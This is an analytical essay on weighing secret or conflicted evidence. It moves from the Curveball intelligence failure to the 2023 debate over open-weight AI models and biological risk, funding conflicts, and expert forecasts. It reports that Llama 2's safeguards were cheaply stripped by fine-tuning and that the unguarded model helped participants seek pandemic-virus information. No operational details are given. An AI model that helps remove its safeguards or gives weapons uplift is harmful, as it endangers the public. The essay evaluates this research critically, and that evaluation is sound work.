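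In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, that the claim that Iraq had mobile germ factories came from "multiple sensitive sources". This was literally true, but it would have been far more useful to say that almost everything came from one man whom the CIA had never been able to question.

### Grading the source and the information

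Analysts already had a tool that could have exposed this problem, the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. NATO still uses a version of it. An analyst gives each item a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information, and is supposed to judge the two separately.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
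|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Curveball should have started as an F, because he was new and had no record. His hundred reports did not give him a record, because only reports that someone has checked count toward one. Analysts had confirmed some of the places he described, but that showed only that he had been there or read about them. By the end of 2002, anyone who knew about the lunch would have found a D easier to defend.

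His central claim deserved a 3. It fitted Iraq's history of concealment and was technically feasible, but nobody had found a factory. A grader who gave weight to the wall might have given it a 4. The claim would have gone into the estimate as F3, or as D4 if the grader knew everything the CIA knew. Either grade would have seemed inconsistent with the words "high confidence".

Instead, the estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". According to the WMD Commission, the analysts apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but most readers would take the word to mean that he was reliable. The code has separate scales for the source and the report to prevent this confusion.

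The grading system would not have been foolproof. Under NATO's 2003 wording, an item was graded 1 if the confirming information definitely came from a different source, whether or not that source was reliable. A hurried analyst could have counted the civil engineer and the major as confirmation and upgraded Curveball's claim to F1.

Analysts also apply the grades less carefully than they are supposed to. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review older research in which people who assigned codes mostly chose matching pairs, such as B2 or C3, as if the letter determined the number. In another early study, US army captains used the codes in two tasks, and in a third of cases their answers were inconsistent or too close to call. Kelly and colleagues also ran experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw codes with no report attached,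 rated how accurate, informative and usable such information would be, and rated the same codes again later. The researchers expected people to be least consistent when the letter and number conflicted most, as in A5. They found no clear support for this, and ratings were steadiest for codes that conflicted moderately, such as A3. Analysts and the public responded in broadly similar ways, so familiarity with the system did not seem to help much. The experiments did not test F or 6, the grades that matter most for a new source with a new story.

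### Probability, confidence and descriptions of sources

US intelligence agencies now have written rules about much of what went wrong. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, issued the first versions in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is the current rule on analysis and gives words of probability fixed meanings, so "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Analysts must treat confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning, as separate from probability, and they may not put the two in the same sentence.

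In 2002 the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons, which runs likelihood and confidence together. Under the present rule, an analyst might have written that Iraq was likely to have such weapons and, in a separate sentence, that confidence was low because the newest evidence came from one unvetted informant. The two cannot be fully separated, because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, nobody can sensibly give an event a 99% probability and have low confidence in that figure. An analyst can also follow every rule and still be wrong. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, treats good method, accuracy and usefulness to decision-makers as separate tests, none of them perfect.

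A companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to describe whatever affects a source's quality, such as access, motive, possible bias and whether anyone has validated it. It also strongly encourages them to summarize which sources matter most and which corroborate each other. Such a summary would have exposed the problem with Curveball. But the directive requires agencies to remove sourcing information from anything they intend to release to the public, so outsiders get the conclusion without the details that would help them judge it.

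### Tucker's account of unreliable witnesses

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker thinks the Admiralty code is incomplete. In *From Unreliable Sources*, he translates its two scales into Bayesian terms. Credibility corresponds roughly to the probability of the claim before the report arrives, and reliability to the probability of getting the report if the claim is true. Analysts who use the code record both grades but never combine them or ask how likely the report would be if the claim were false. Tucker adds that most sources reportedly receive a B2, a grade that sounds useful without committing the analyst to much.

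Tucker mainly distinguishes between passing on knowledge and generating it. A report loses reliability every time someone passes it on. If an informant preserves half of the information and an intermediary preserves 90% of that, the analyst gets 45%. Several poor witnesses can still generate knowledge if they agree on something that they would be unlikely to agree on by chance. Tucker imagines asking a man for a seven-digit code that he can't remember, so he blurts out a guess. If a second person, who has had no contact with the first, blurts out the same number, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, and the number almost certainly means something. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because seven people who are guessing will all say yes about once in 128 tries.

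Tucker would have an analyst first ask whether the witnesses' agreement is too specific to be a coincidence. The analyst would then trace how the information reached each witness, in case they copied each other or conspired, and only then ask what the common origin of their accounts was. It could be a real factory, a familiar telephone number or a rival spy agency.

He goes too far when he says that a single source can never make a claim more probable than the source is reliable. Suppose an informant would report a real factory only half the time but would almost never invent one. His report alone would be strong evidence, because the likelihood ratio would be high. Curveball's ratio was low because an asylum seeker with some technical knowledge had a strong reason to tell such a story whether or not it was true.

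Tucker also writes that a second independent witness to the mobile factories would have made their existence almost certain, and that there was none. In 2002, however, analysts believed they had three besides Curveball. Their agreement was weaker evidence than the seven-digit example suggests, because they mainly shared the general idea of mobile facilities, which UN inspectors had already found discussed in similar form in Iraqi military documents. Exiles who wanted Saddam gone could have arrived at the same story separately, even if no factory existed. Tucker makes this point about defectors' more general claims, which he says their shared interests made likely whether or not they were true. He suspects that the stories would have led back to political organisations in the West, but the WMD Commission found no link between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress.

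### Judging the claim from outside

A listener in February 2003 could not have graded Curveball, but Powell's description of him contained some clues. Powell said that his witness was hiding in another country, and did not say that any American had interviewed him. He described what his sources could know, but not what they stood to gain or how anyone had tested their honesty. He also said there could be "no doubt" that Iraq had biological weapons, rather than giving a probability or a level of confidence.

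Some outsiders noticed the weakness. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), evidently written before the invasion, held that the claims about mobile laboratories could well be true but might also be exaggerations by defectors eager to prove their worth. That was a sound judgement on the public evidence, and outsiders could reach it without secret documents by considering the defectors' motives.

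Outsiders can use many of the analysts' tools. They can treat every unnamed source as an F, whatever rank or job the claimant says it has. They can also ask the claimant about the factors listed in ICD 206, even though the agencies remove that information before publication. Tucker's second stage is the most useful, because outsiders can often find out that several reports share an origin without learning the secret evidence itself. They can also believe a general claim more than a detailed one that depends on it. In 2003 it was reasonable to think that Iraq had probably kept some weapons and to be much less sure about the 18 trucks, since the trucks could not exist unless the broader suspicion was at least partly true.

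*National Security Fact Deference*, a Virginia Law Review article on how far judges should accept the government's factual claims, argues that judges should ask both whether officials had better access to information and whether they used it reliably. The CIA had satellites, foreign partners and a large staff, but for four years it failed to get a proper interview with its most important witness.

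People with access to secret material often misjudge its value. *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets*, a blog post by a former military intelligence officer, reprints the advice that Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, says he gave Henry Kissinger in 1968. Ellsberg warned that people who gain access to secret material soon stop listening to anyone without it, and take two or three years to learn that the material is often wrong.

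None of this justifies rejecting secret evidence as a rule. *Should we Defer to Secret Evidence?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the legal scholar Stuart Benjamin on cases that turned out both ways. Doubters were right about the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration misrepresented in the run-up to full-scale war in Vietnam. But many people wrongly believed that Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 as a Soviet spy, was innocent, and the government had evidence of his guilt that it did not show the public. Benjamin groups Alger Hiss, an American official accused of spying for the Soviet Union, with Rosenberg.

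Benjamin picked these examples to show that secret evidence can be sound or unsound, so an outsider can't use them to estimate how often it is sound. They do show that a good reason for secrecy does little to establish that the evidence is sound. In the Rosenberg case, publishing the decoded Soviet messages would have revealed that American codebreakers could read them. In Curveball's case, CIA officers feared that exposing him would get his family in Iraq killed. Both reasons were serious, but only the evidence in the Rosenberg case was true. The messages were also better evidence than Curveball's word, because Soviet officers had written them for each other and weren't trying to persuade Americans. An outsider who knew only what kind of evidence the messages were could have given them more weight.

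The post suggests two remedies. One is to let unusually trustworthy people, such as judges with lifetime appointments or bipartisan committees, see the evidence so they can vouch for it. The other is to punish claimants who turn out to have misled the public, which works only if the truth comes out while they still have something to lose. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports 15 months after Powell's speech, when most of the officials involved were still in public life. The decoded messages about Rosenberg stayed secret until 1995, too late to reward or punish most of the people who had vouched for his guilt.

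## The 2023 case against open-weight models and its funders

Listeners in 2003 could not tell what Curveball stood to gain from his story. In the 2023 dispute over AI models that anyone can download, most of what the participants stood to gain was on the public record, and enough of the evidence was public for outsiders to check whether those interests had mattered. The experiments used models that are now long obsolete.

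### The argument for restricting weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model privately and retrain it. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their weights secret and offered their models through online services, where they could monitor requests and repair failed safeguards. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023. Within two days, users had retrained one of the models to stop refusing requests and shared their version.

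In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the case against publishing weights. They expected future models to make it easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons. They argued that no known method would reliably stop people from stripping the safeguards out of a downloaded model, and that a developer who discovered a danger after release could not recall the copies. Openness would also help defenders less than it does with ordinary software, because flaws in a model are harder to fix. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then, and that existing models arguably fell below the dangerous threshold, but concluded that developers should keep some highly capable models closed, at least at first.

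The argument depends most on its first step, the claim that the model could help an attacker, because removing safeguards matters only if that claim is true. Much of the public evidence for it came from Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT.

### Two experiments at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long exercise in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and described how scientists obtain them. The paper's evidence is what each group then reported learning. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

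In their methods section, the researchers describe the work more modestly, as a "qualitative classroom exercise". No group worked with search engines alone, and participants could also search the web on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots contributed. The researchers proposed outside testing before release, removing the most dangerous papers from training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, all of which are compatible with publishing a model's weights.

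In the group's second paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants spent one to three hours asking two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, one with Meta's safeguards and one without, how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers told them to state their pretended intentions openly. They reasoned that even Meta's imperfect safeguards would catch such blatant requests, so the guarded version would behave like a future model with near-perfect safeguards.

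The guarded version almost always refused, and the other version almost always tried to help. The researchers scored the conversations against a private checklist of the information someone would need. Nobody obtained all of it, though one participant came very close. The researchers could extract all of it themselves in under an hour, but they already knew which of the model's answers to ignore.

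This is good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of removing them at $200, against several million dollars to train the original model. But the experiment did not show that the unguarded model was any better than a search engine, because again there was no comparison group with only the internet. The researchers had found a complete set of information in published sources, so they knew that an expert could do without a chatbot, but not how far a novice would get without one.

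Gopal and colleagues reasonably withheld the checklist and most of the conversations as information hazards. But secrecy doesn't explain why the study had no internet-only group, because they could have reported how many items such a group found without revealing the items.

### 1a3orn's critique

In late 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn checked the sources that Seger and colleagues had cited on biological risk. By the blogger's tests, a model adds to the danger only if it gives people help they can't easily get elsewhere and the lack of that help is what stops them. Physics textbooks, for instance, fail the second test for atomic bombs because the obstacle is getting uranium. The blogger found no public evidence in the cited work that language models met both conditions.

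There was also less evidence than the number of citations suggested. One cited paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), argued that language models could make existing knowledge more accessible. It was an overview that reported no new experiments and cited the classroom exercise. Other policy documents also cited the exercise. A reader who counted these as separate confirmations would have made the same mistake as the analysts who counted Curveball's reports that way, with less excuse, because anyone could read the original.

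1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, which had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, slightly at the time and probably greatly within two or three years. Anthropic had made the comparison that the MIT papers lacked, but it had published only its conclusion.

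1a3orn then looked at who had funded the research. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, had funded the second MIT experiment. It had also given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, the non-profit where Esvelt and several of his co-authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The overview's author had received a smaller grant. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Perhaps the funder sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and the researchers happened to leave out the control groups. Or perhaps it wanted papers to cite in support of a policy it already favoured, and got them. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

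A more ordinary explanation fits at least as well. A funder that worries about AI will tend to choose researchers who share that worry, and they may design experiments to demonstrate a danger they already believe in, without anyone asking for a particular result. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy wrote that the funder had almost never asked them to work on anything specific. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. That would be surprising if it were buying conclusions, though its funding could still tilt the research overall.

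1a3orn also overstated the policy paper's recommendations, describing it as an argument for banning powerful open models. Seger and colleagues had recommended risk assessments and keeping some future models closed, and said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky. 1a3orn later conceded paying too little attention to this distinction, but complained that the paper discussed models of the indefinite future when describing dangers and present ones when recommending policy.

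### The reply about future models

One of the hackathon paper's authors publicly agreed that an internet-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said that the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the study did not show that existing open models made novices more dangerous. The author's main point concerned future models. In the author's view, a chatbot matters less as a store of facts than as a cheap expert tutor that can explain an experiment and answer follow-up questions. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

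The blogger won the argument about the experiment, and the author barely contested it. The hackathon participants failed to get everything they needed, and Gopal and colleagues concluded that more capable models would succeed. The conclusion would have been the same if the participants had succeeded. An experiment that leads to one conclusion whatever happens has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the hackathon gave the forecast hardly any support, although the blogger's criticism didn't refute the forecast itself. The author nearly conceded this by saying that the team could perhaps have made its case without the hackathon, but that policymakers would have found the point less clear.

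The forecast has held up better than the experiment. Someone who expected models to become expert tutors would have predicted something like o3's later success at virology troubleshooting. That success doesn't settle whether novices mainly lack a tutor, and neither does the bet on drug research, because drug researchers already have training and laboratories. Researchers still cite the hackathon, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does, but later trials with an internet-only group have replaced it as evidence.

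An employee of SecureBio said the critique had not mentioned that people who work on these risks have often become convinced partly by things they cannot safely publish. The employee admitted that this makes errors hard to catch, such as when someone has misread a dangerous example. 1a3orn replied that a group using secret information to argue for laws must be beyond reproach in its reasoning, evidence and funding. 1a3orn said it should also explain what would count against its view and pay informed opponents to work with it.

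The employee objected that democracies often base security laws on what only intelligence agencies know. That is true, but legislators can at least demand to see an agency's files, and Iraq shows that even that check can fail badly. 1a3orn's standard is too strict as a condition for believing a group at all, because hardly anyone would meet it. It works better as a list of ways a group could earn more belief. A paid opponent with access to the hackathon's plans would probably have asked for the missing control group before the experiment began.

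### The arithmetic of a stake

Anyone can see from the published methods that the MIT experiments had no internet-only group, so the funder's name adds little. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word about its 150 hours of testing, so the company's interests matter a great deal.

Suppose again that an outsider gives a claim a 10% chance before hearing a warning. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

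| Claimant | Chance of warning if the claim is true | Chance of warning if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Gains from being believed | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Loses from being believed | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |

In the second row, the claimant's stake doubles the chance of a false warning, but belief still rises from 10% to 14%. If the motive were so strong that the claimant would warn whether or not the claim was true, the ratio would be 1 and belief would stay at 10%. Belief would fall below 10% only if the claimant were more likely to warn when the claim was false than when it was true, and a motive to warn doesn't have that effect. "They would say that anyway" is therefore a reason to give a warning little or no weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

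The third row describes a warning against interest. This claimant speaks up only half the time when the danger is real, but hardly ever when it isn't, so a warning is strong evidence. The same reluctance makes silence less reassuring. Belief in the danger falls from 10% to about 1.6% if a neutral claimant who has looked into the matter says nothing, but only to about 5.5% if the reluctant claimant stays silent.

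### Stakes on every side

Gopal and colleagues present their warning as going against their own interests, describing themselves as makers of open-source software who "profoundly regret these findings". But the software they cite is for laboratory automation, and the law they proposed would not have affected it. That law would have made developers of frontier models liable for catastrophic damage, whoever caused it, if they released their models' weights or failed to keep them secure. Developers who released weights would also have had to insure against such damage.

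Seven of the nine authors listed SecureBio as an affiliation, an organisation that has a reason to exist only if the danger is real. Esvelt was also affiliated with SecureDNA, a foundation that screens DNA orders, and the first paper had recommended universal screening. These ties put the authors closer to the second row of the table than the third, but they don't suggest bad faith, since people usually join such groups because they are already worried.

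Companies that sell closed models had the clearest commercial interest, because restricting open weights would remove competitors that cost nothing to download. Seger and colleagues list both competition and misuse among the reasons companies gave for keeping models private. Critics often go further and say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to win regulation that suits them. That charge has some force here. Anthropic's 2023 warning was about models without safeguards, and anyone can make such a model from published weights. The liability law would have cost a closed company little unless someone stole or leaked its weights.

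The same warnings can also hurt the company that makes them, because they may lead governments to regulate its products and customers to worry about them. Outsiders can check whether the rule a company asks for would bind the company itself. A company that calls for outside testing of every large model, including its own, comes closer to warning against its own interest than one that calls for stopping rivals from publishing weights. This check is imperfect, because a rich company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one.

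Developers who publish model weights benefit if regulators think the danger is exaggerated. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it did not support the popular concerns. Four of its 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, companies that have released open-weight models. Readers don't need to discount the paper's criticism that the classroom exercise lacked an internet baseline, because they can confirm it themselves.

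Peppin and colleagues write in a caption that every study comparing models with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk, but the table it describes lists one such study, by Anthropic, as having found "minor uplift" of unclear statistical significance. They also infer from the lack of significant differences that models did not meaningfully increase the risk, although small studies can easily miss a moderate effect. Errors like these are common in reviews and need not reflect an employer's influence, but they favour the side in which some of the authors had a stake.

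Scientists who want to use the models have interests too. Soice and colleagues estimated that developers could remove nearly all of the risk by leaving less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, out of the training data. Most of those papers would be in virology, so virologists would lose the most help from future models. A virologist who asks for the restriction despite that loss therefore deserves more weight than one who calls the danger overblown, who may be right but is also defending a useful tool. For the same reason, the research funded by Open Philanthropy that played down AI's contribution deserves more weight than an identical paper from a company that releases open models.

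### Sponsorship in medicine

Medicine has far better data than AI on how much a stake in the result distorts research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Weaker methods, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often.

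In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) examined psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. This comparison avoids much of the bias that would arise if companies chose to fund the most promising trials. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid. In one example from the research, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three with other funding. Oostrom found that publication bias, the tendency for disappointing trials to stay unpublished, was an important cause, and that registering trials in advance may help.

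Very high success rates are harder to interpret without such a comparison. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those funded partly by industry. These high rates may partly reflect which trials other researchers choose to cite.

If a sponsor's interest can affect the results of randomised, blinded trials, it had more room to affect the MIT experiments, which had neither random assignment nor a control group. The medical figures suggest a smaller distortion than the doubling in the table, but the two are not directly comparable, because the medical figure of 1.27 covers all favourable results, including correct ones, while the table doubles only the false warnings. Medical sponsors also usually want reassuring results about their own products. An AI company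 has the same motive when it tests a model it is about to sell, but the opposite motive when it discusses a rival's open model.

### Whether disclosure helps

Gopal and colleagues named their funder in the paper, which let 1a3orn trace the funding. But disclosure may help most readers less than it seems to. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can even make advice worse. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students either guessed the value of jars of coins after a ten-second look or examined the jars closely and advised the guessers.

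The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested $16.48. Those who earned more when the guesses were too high suggested $20.16 if the guessers did not know about the conflict, and $24.16 if they did. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. A second experiment, with 261 people and house prices, found something similar. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

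Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. In an experiment described in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), advisers could profit by recommending the worse of two gambles. Of the people who got this bad advice, 52% followed it when they did not know about the conflict and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable refusing it, as though that would be an accusation. They were less likely to give in when they could decide in private. An official meeting a company's scientists in person might therefore feel more of this pressure than someone reading a policy paper at home, who should feel little.

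Other experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Most bias in real conflicts of interest is unintentional, so there is often no lie to detect. That seems true of the MIT papers, whose authors reported most of the facts that critics later used against them.

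Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted conflicted advice when they also received unconflicted advice, but only under nearly perfect conditions. Almost everyone in the open-weights dispute had a stake in it, but a reader could at least compare Gopal and colleagues with Peppin and colleagues, who had opposing stakes. Both groups thought that the language models of the time had not crossed a dangerous threshold, and neither ruled out that later models would.

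## Expert forecasts of AI biological risk and what a track record shows

People who forecast whether later AI models would become dangerous left a record that outsiders can check. Goldman thought track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. The outcomes of some forecasts about AI and biology are now known. They show a good deal about how well experts predict what AI systems can do, but almost nothing about how well anyone predicts attacks.

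### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The most detailed forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity between December 2024 and February 2025. Most had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. It also surveyed 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events in tournaments.

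Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability. The experts' median estimate was initially 0.3% a year, or about 3% over a decade if the risk stays constant. It rose to 1.5% a year, or about 14% over a decade, if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

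Most participants did not expect an AI system to do that well until after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 already did. According to TIME, study co-author Seth Donoughe of SecureBio had been testing AI systems for this ability without the forecasters' knowledge. The institute thinks AI had probably gained a second of the thirteen abilities as well.

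TIME reported in a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That follows only if the experts' conditional forecasts still hold once the condition is met, and they may not. An expert who expected the result after 2030 but was asked to imagine it by early 2026 was also imagining that AI in general was advancing faster than expected. Part of the rise to 1.5% may reflect other effects of that faster progress.

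*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which the institute questioned 77 people some months after o3's result. The question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage and covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys aren't closely comparable, because the later one used mostly different kinds of forecasters in different proportions, and some AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. Still, if forecasters had reacted to o3 as the first group said they would, the figure should have been much higher. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again.

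### Errors in both directions

Experts have made mistakes like the one about o3 in other forecasts about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, pandemics, climate and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

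Experts do not always underestimate AI, so an expert warning is not necessarily an understatement. Before the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were published, the 77 people in the later survey predicted them. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet to complete the core tasks, but both figures were too high.

| Forecasters | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI and internet |
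|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

Biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the virologists in accuracy. The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one trial. The superforecasters' success is also less impressive beside their record from 2022. They did best on the trial because they guessed low and the results came in low, but the same tendency had made them the worst group on AI benchmarks, where the results came in high.

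Forecasters have underestimated how well AI does on written tests and overestimated how much it helps beginners in the laboratory. A warning that AI will soon pass some expert examination therefore deserves more belief than it would have in 2022, but this evidence gives no similar reason to believe that its passing means novices will succeed in the laboratory.

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also been asked how their estimates would change if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. In that case, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Written forecasts like this are useful because outsiders can see in advance which public result ought to change expert opinion,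 and roughly how much.

### Why a quiet year proves so little

These results don't show how well experts forecast attacks or epidemics. It is too early to score the forecasts for 2028, and scoring them will be nearly impossible even once the year is over. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the true annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. One year without an epidemic therefore favours the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.012, and it would take about 90 such years in a row to reach a ratio of 3.

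An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1 if everyone agreed that people had caused it, but they might not agree. In 2017 the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The terms, which UnHerd quotes, were specific. COVID-19 then killed millions, but its origin is still in dispute. The bet had expired but was still unsettled in June 2021, when Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, discussed whether it was time to name a winner.

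### Amodei's warning to the Senate

The best-known forecast about AI and biological weapons is much less precise than Rees's bet. On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee about six months of research with biosecurity experts. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that existing AI systems could fill in some of the more difficult steps in causing biological harm, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that, without proper guardrails, AI systems would fill in all the missing steps, which might make many more people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

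The spoken and reported versions of the warning were simpler than the written one. Amodei left out the condition about guardrails in his spoken remarks, published by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his fear that AI could be used to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons "in as little as two years". The written version is the fairest one to use when scoring the forecast.

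The forecast's window closed in July 2026, and it is still unclear whether he was right. He did not predict an attack, so the absence of one does not prove him wrong. His supporters can point to o3's performance against virologists, and to Anthropic's decision to add protections in 2025 because it could no longer rule out a danger. Sceptics can point to the poor results of the novices in the laboratory trial, who used models from the start of his window. But the trial tested whether people could do the work, and he was talking mainly about missing knowledge. His phrase "substantial risk" is also hard to test because a chief executive, unlike a US intelligence analyst, doesn't have to use probability words with fixed meanings. If he privately meant 20%, he would not be wrong just because the thing didn't happen.

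The evidence that could settle the matter is secret, so only people with access to it know which pieces were missing in 2023 and whether later models filled them in. Amodei called his extrapolation "straightforward", but outsiders cannot repeat it because he did not publish how many of the difficult steps each successive model had completed, which is the trend that matters for weapons. He did publish his estimates of what was driving progress: two to five times as many chips each year, chips that doubled in speed every one to two years, and algorithms that doubled in efficiency every year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 6- to 20-fold a year, or from about 30-fold over two years to 8,000-fold over three. He also offered senators private briefings and said that officials who had already heard the results found them "disquieting". Their reaction is some evidence, though the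 only public description of it came from him.

The condition about guardrails creates a different problem, because companies did add safeguards. A warning that leads to safeguards can prevent the harm it predicted and then look like a false alarm. Amodei could fairly say that nothing happened because people listened, but he could say the same if there had never been any danger. Testing models with the safeguards removed avoids much of this problem, because it measures what a model could do if nobody had acted on the warning. The laboratory trial tested some of its models this way.

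### Hits and false alarms

When single warnings are this hard to score, people tend to judge a claimant by their famous successes, which mean little by themselves. For example, three claimants might each investigate the same ten suspected dangers, two of which turn out to be real.

| Claimant | Warnings about the 2 real dangers | Warnings about the 8 others | Likelihood ratio | Share of warnings that were right |
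|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 2 | 8 | 1 | 20% |
| Warns four times | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Warns twice | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% |

The first claimant has never missed a real danger, but a warning from this person carries no information, because it would have come whether or not the danger was real. Although the third claimant missed half of the real dangers, a warning from that claimant is worth as much as one from the second. But the second claimant's silence is more reassuring than the third's.

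To calculate such a ratio, an outsider needs to know how often a claimant raised a false alarm and how often it looked into a risk and was not worried. Newspapers rarely report the cases where it was not worried. An AI company's statement that a new model raised no serious biological concern is therefore a valuable part of its record, because a company that has never issued one has the same record as the first claimant.

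Good judgement can still produce false alarms. An expert who gives a disaster a 5% chance should expect it not to happen 19 times out of 20, and may still be right to warn about it. But if the expert gives no probability, nobody can tell a reasonable 5% from an overconfident 90%. Blame also pushes people to warn too often. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that analysts are usually blamed more for missing a great disaster than for predicting one that never comes. An agency criticised for a miss can respond by warning more readily. It will then catch more real dangers and raise more false alarms, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

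### Secret forecasts with a published score

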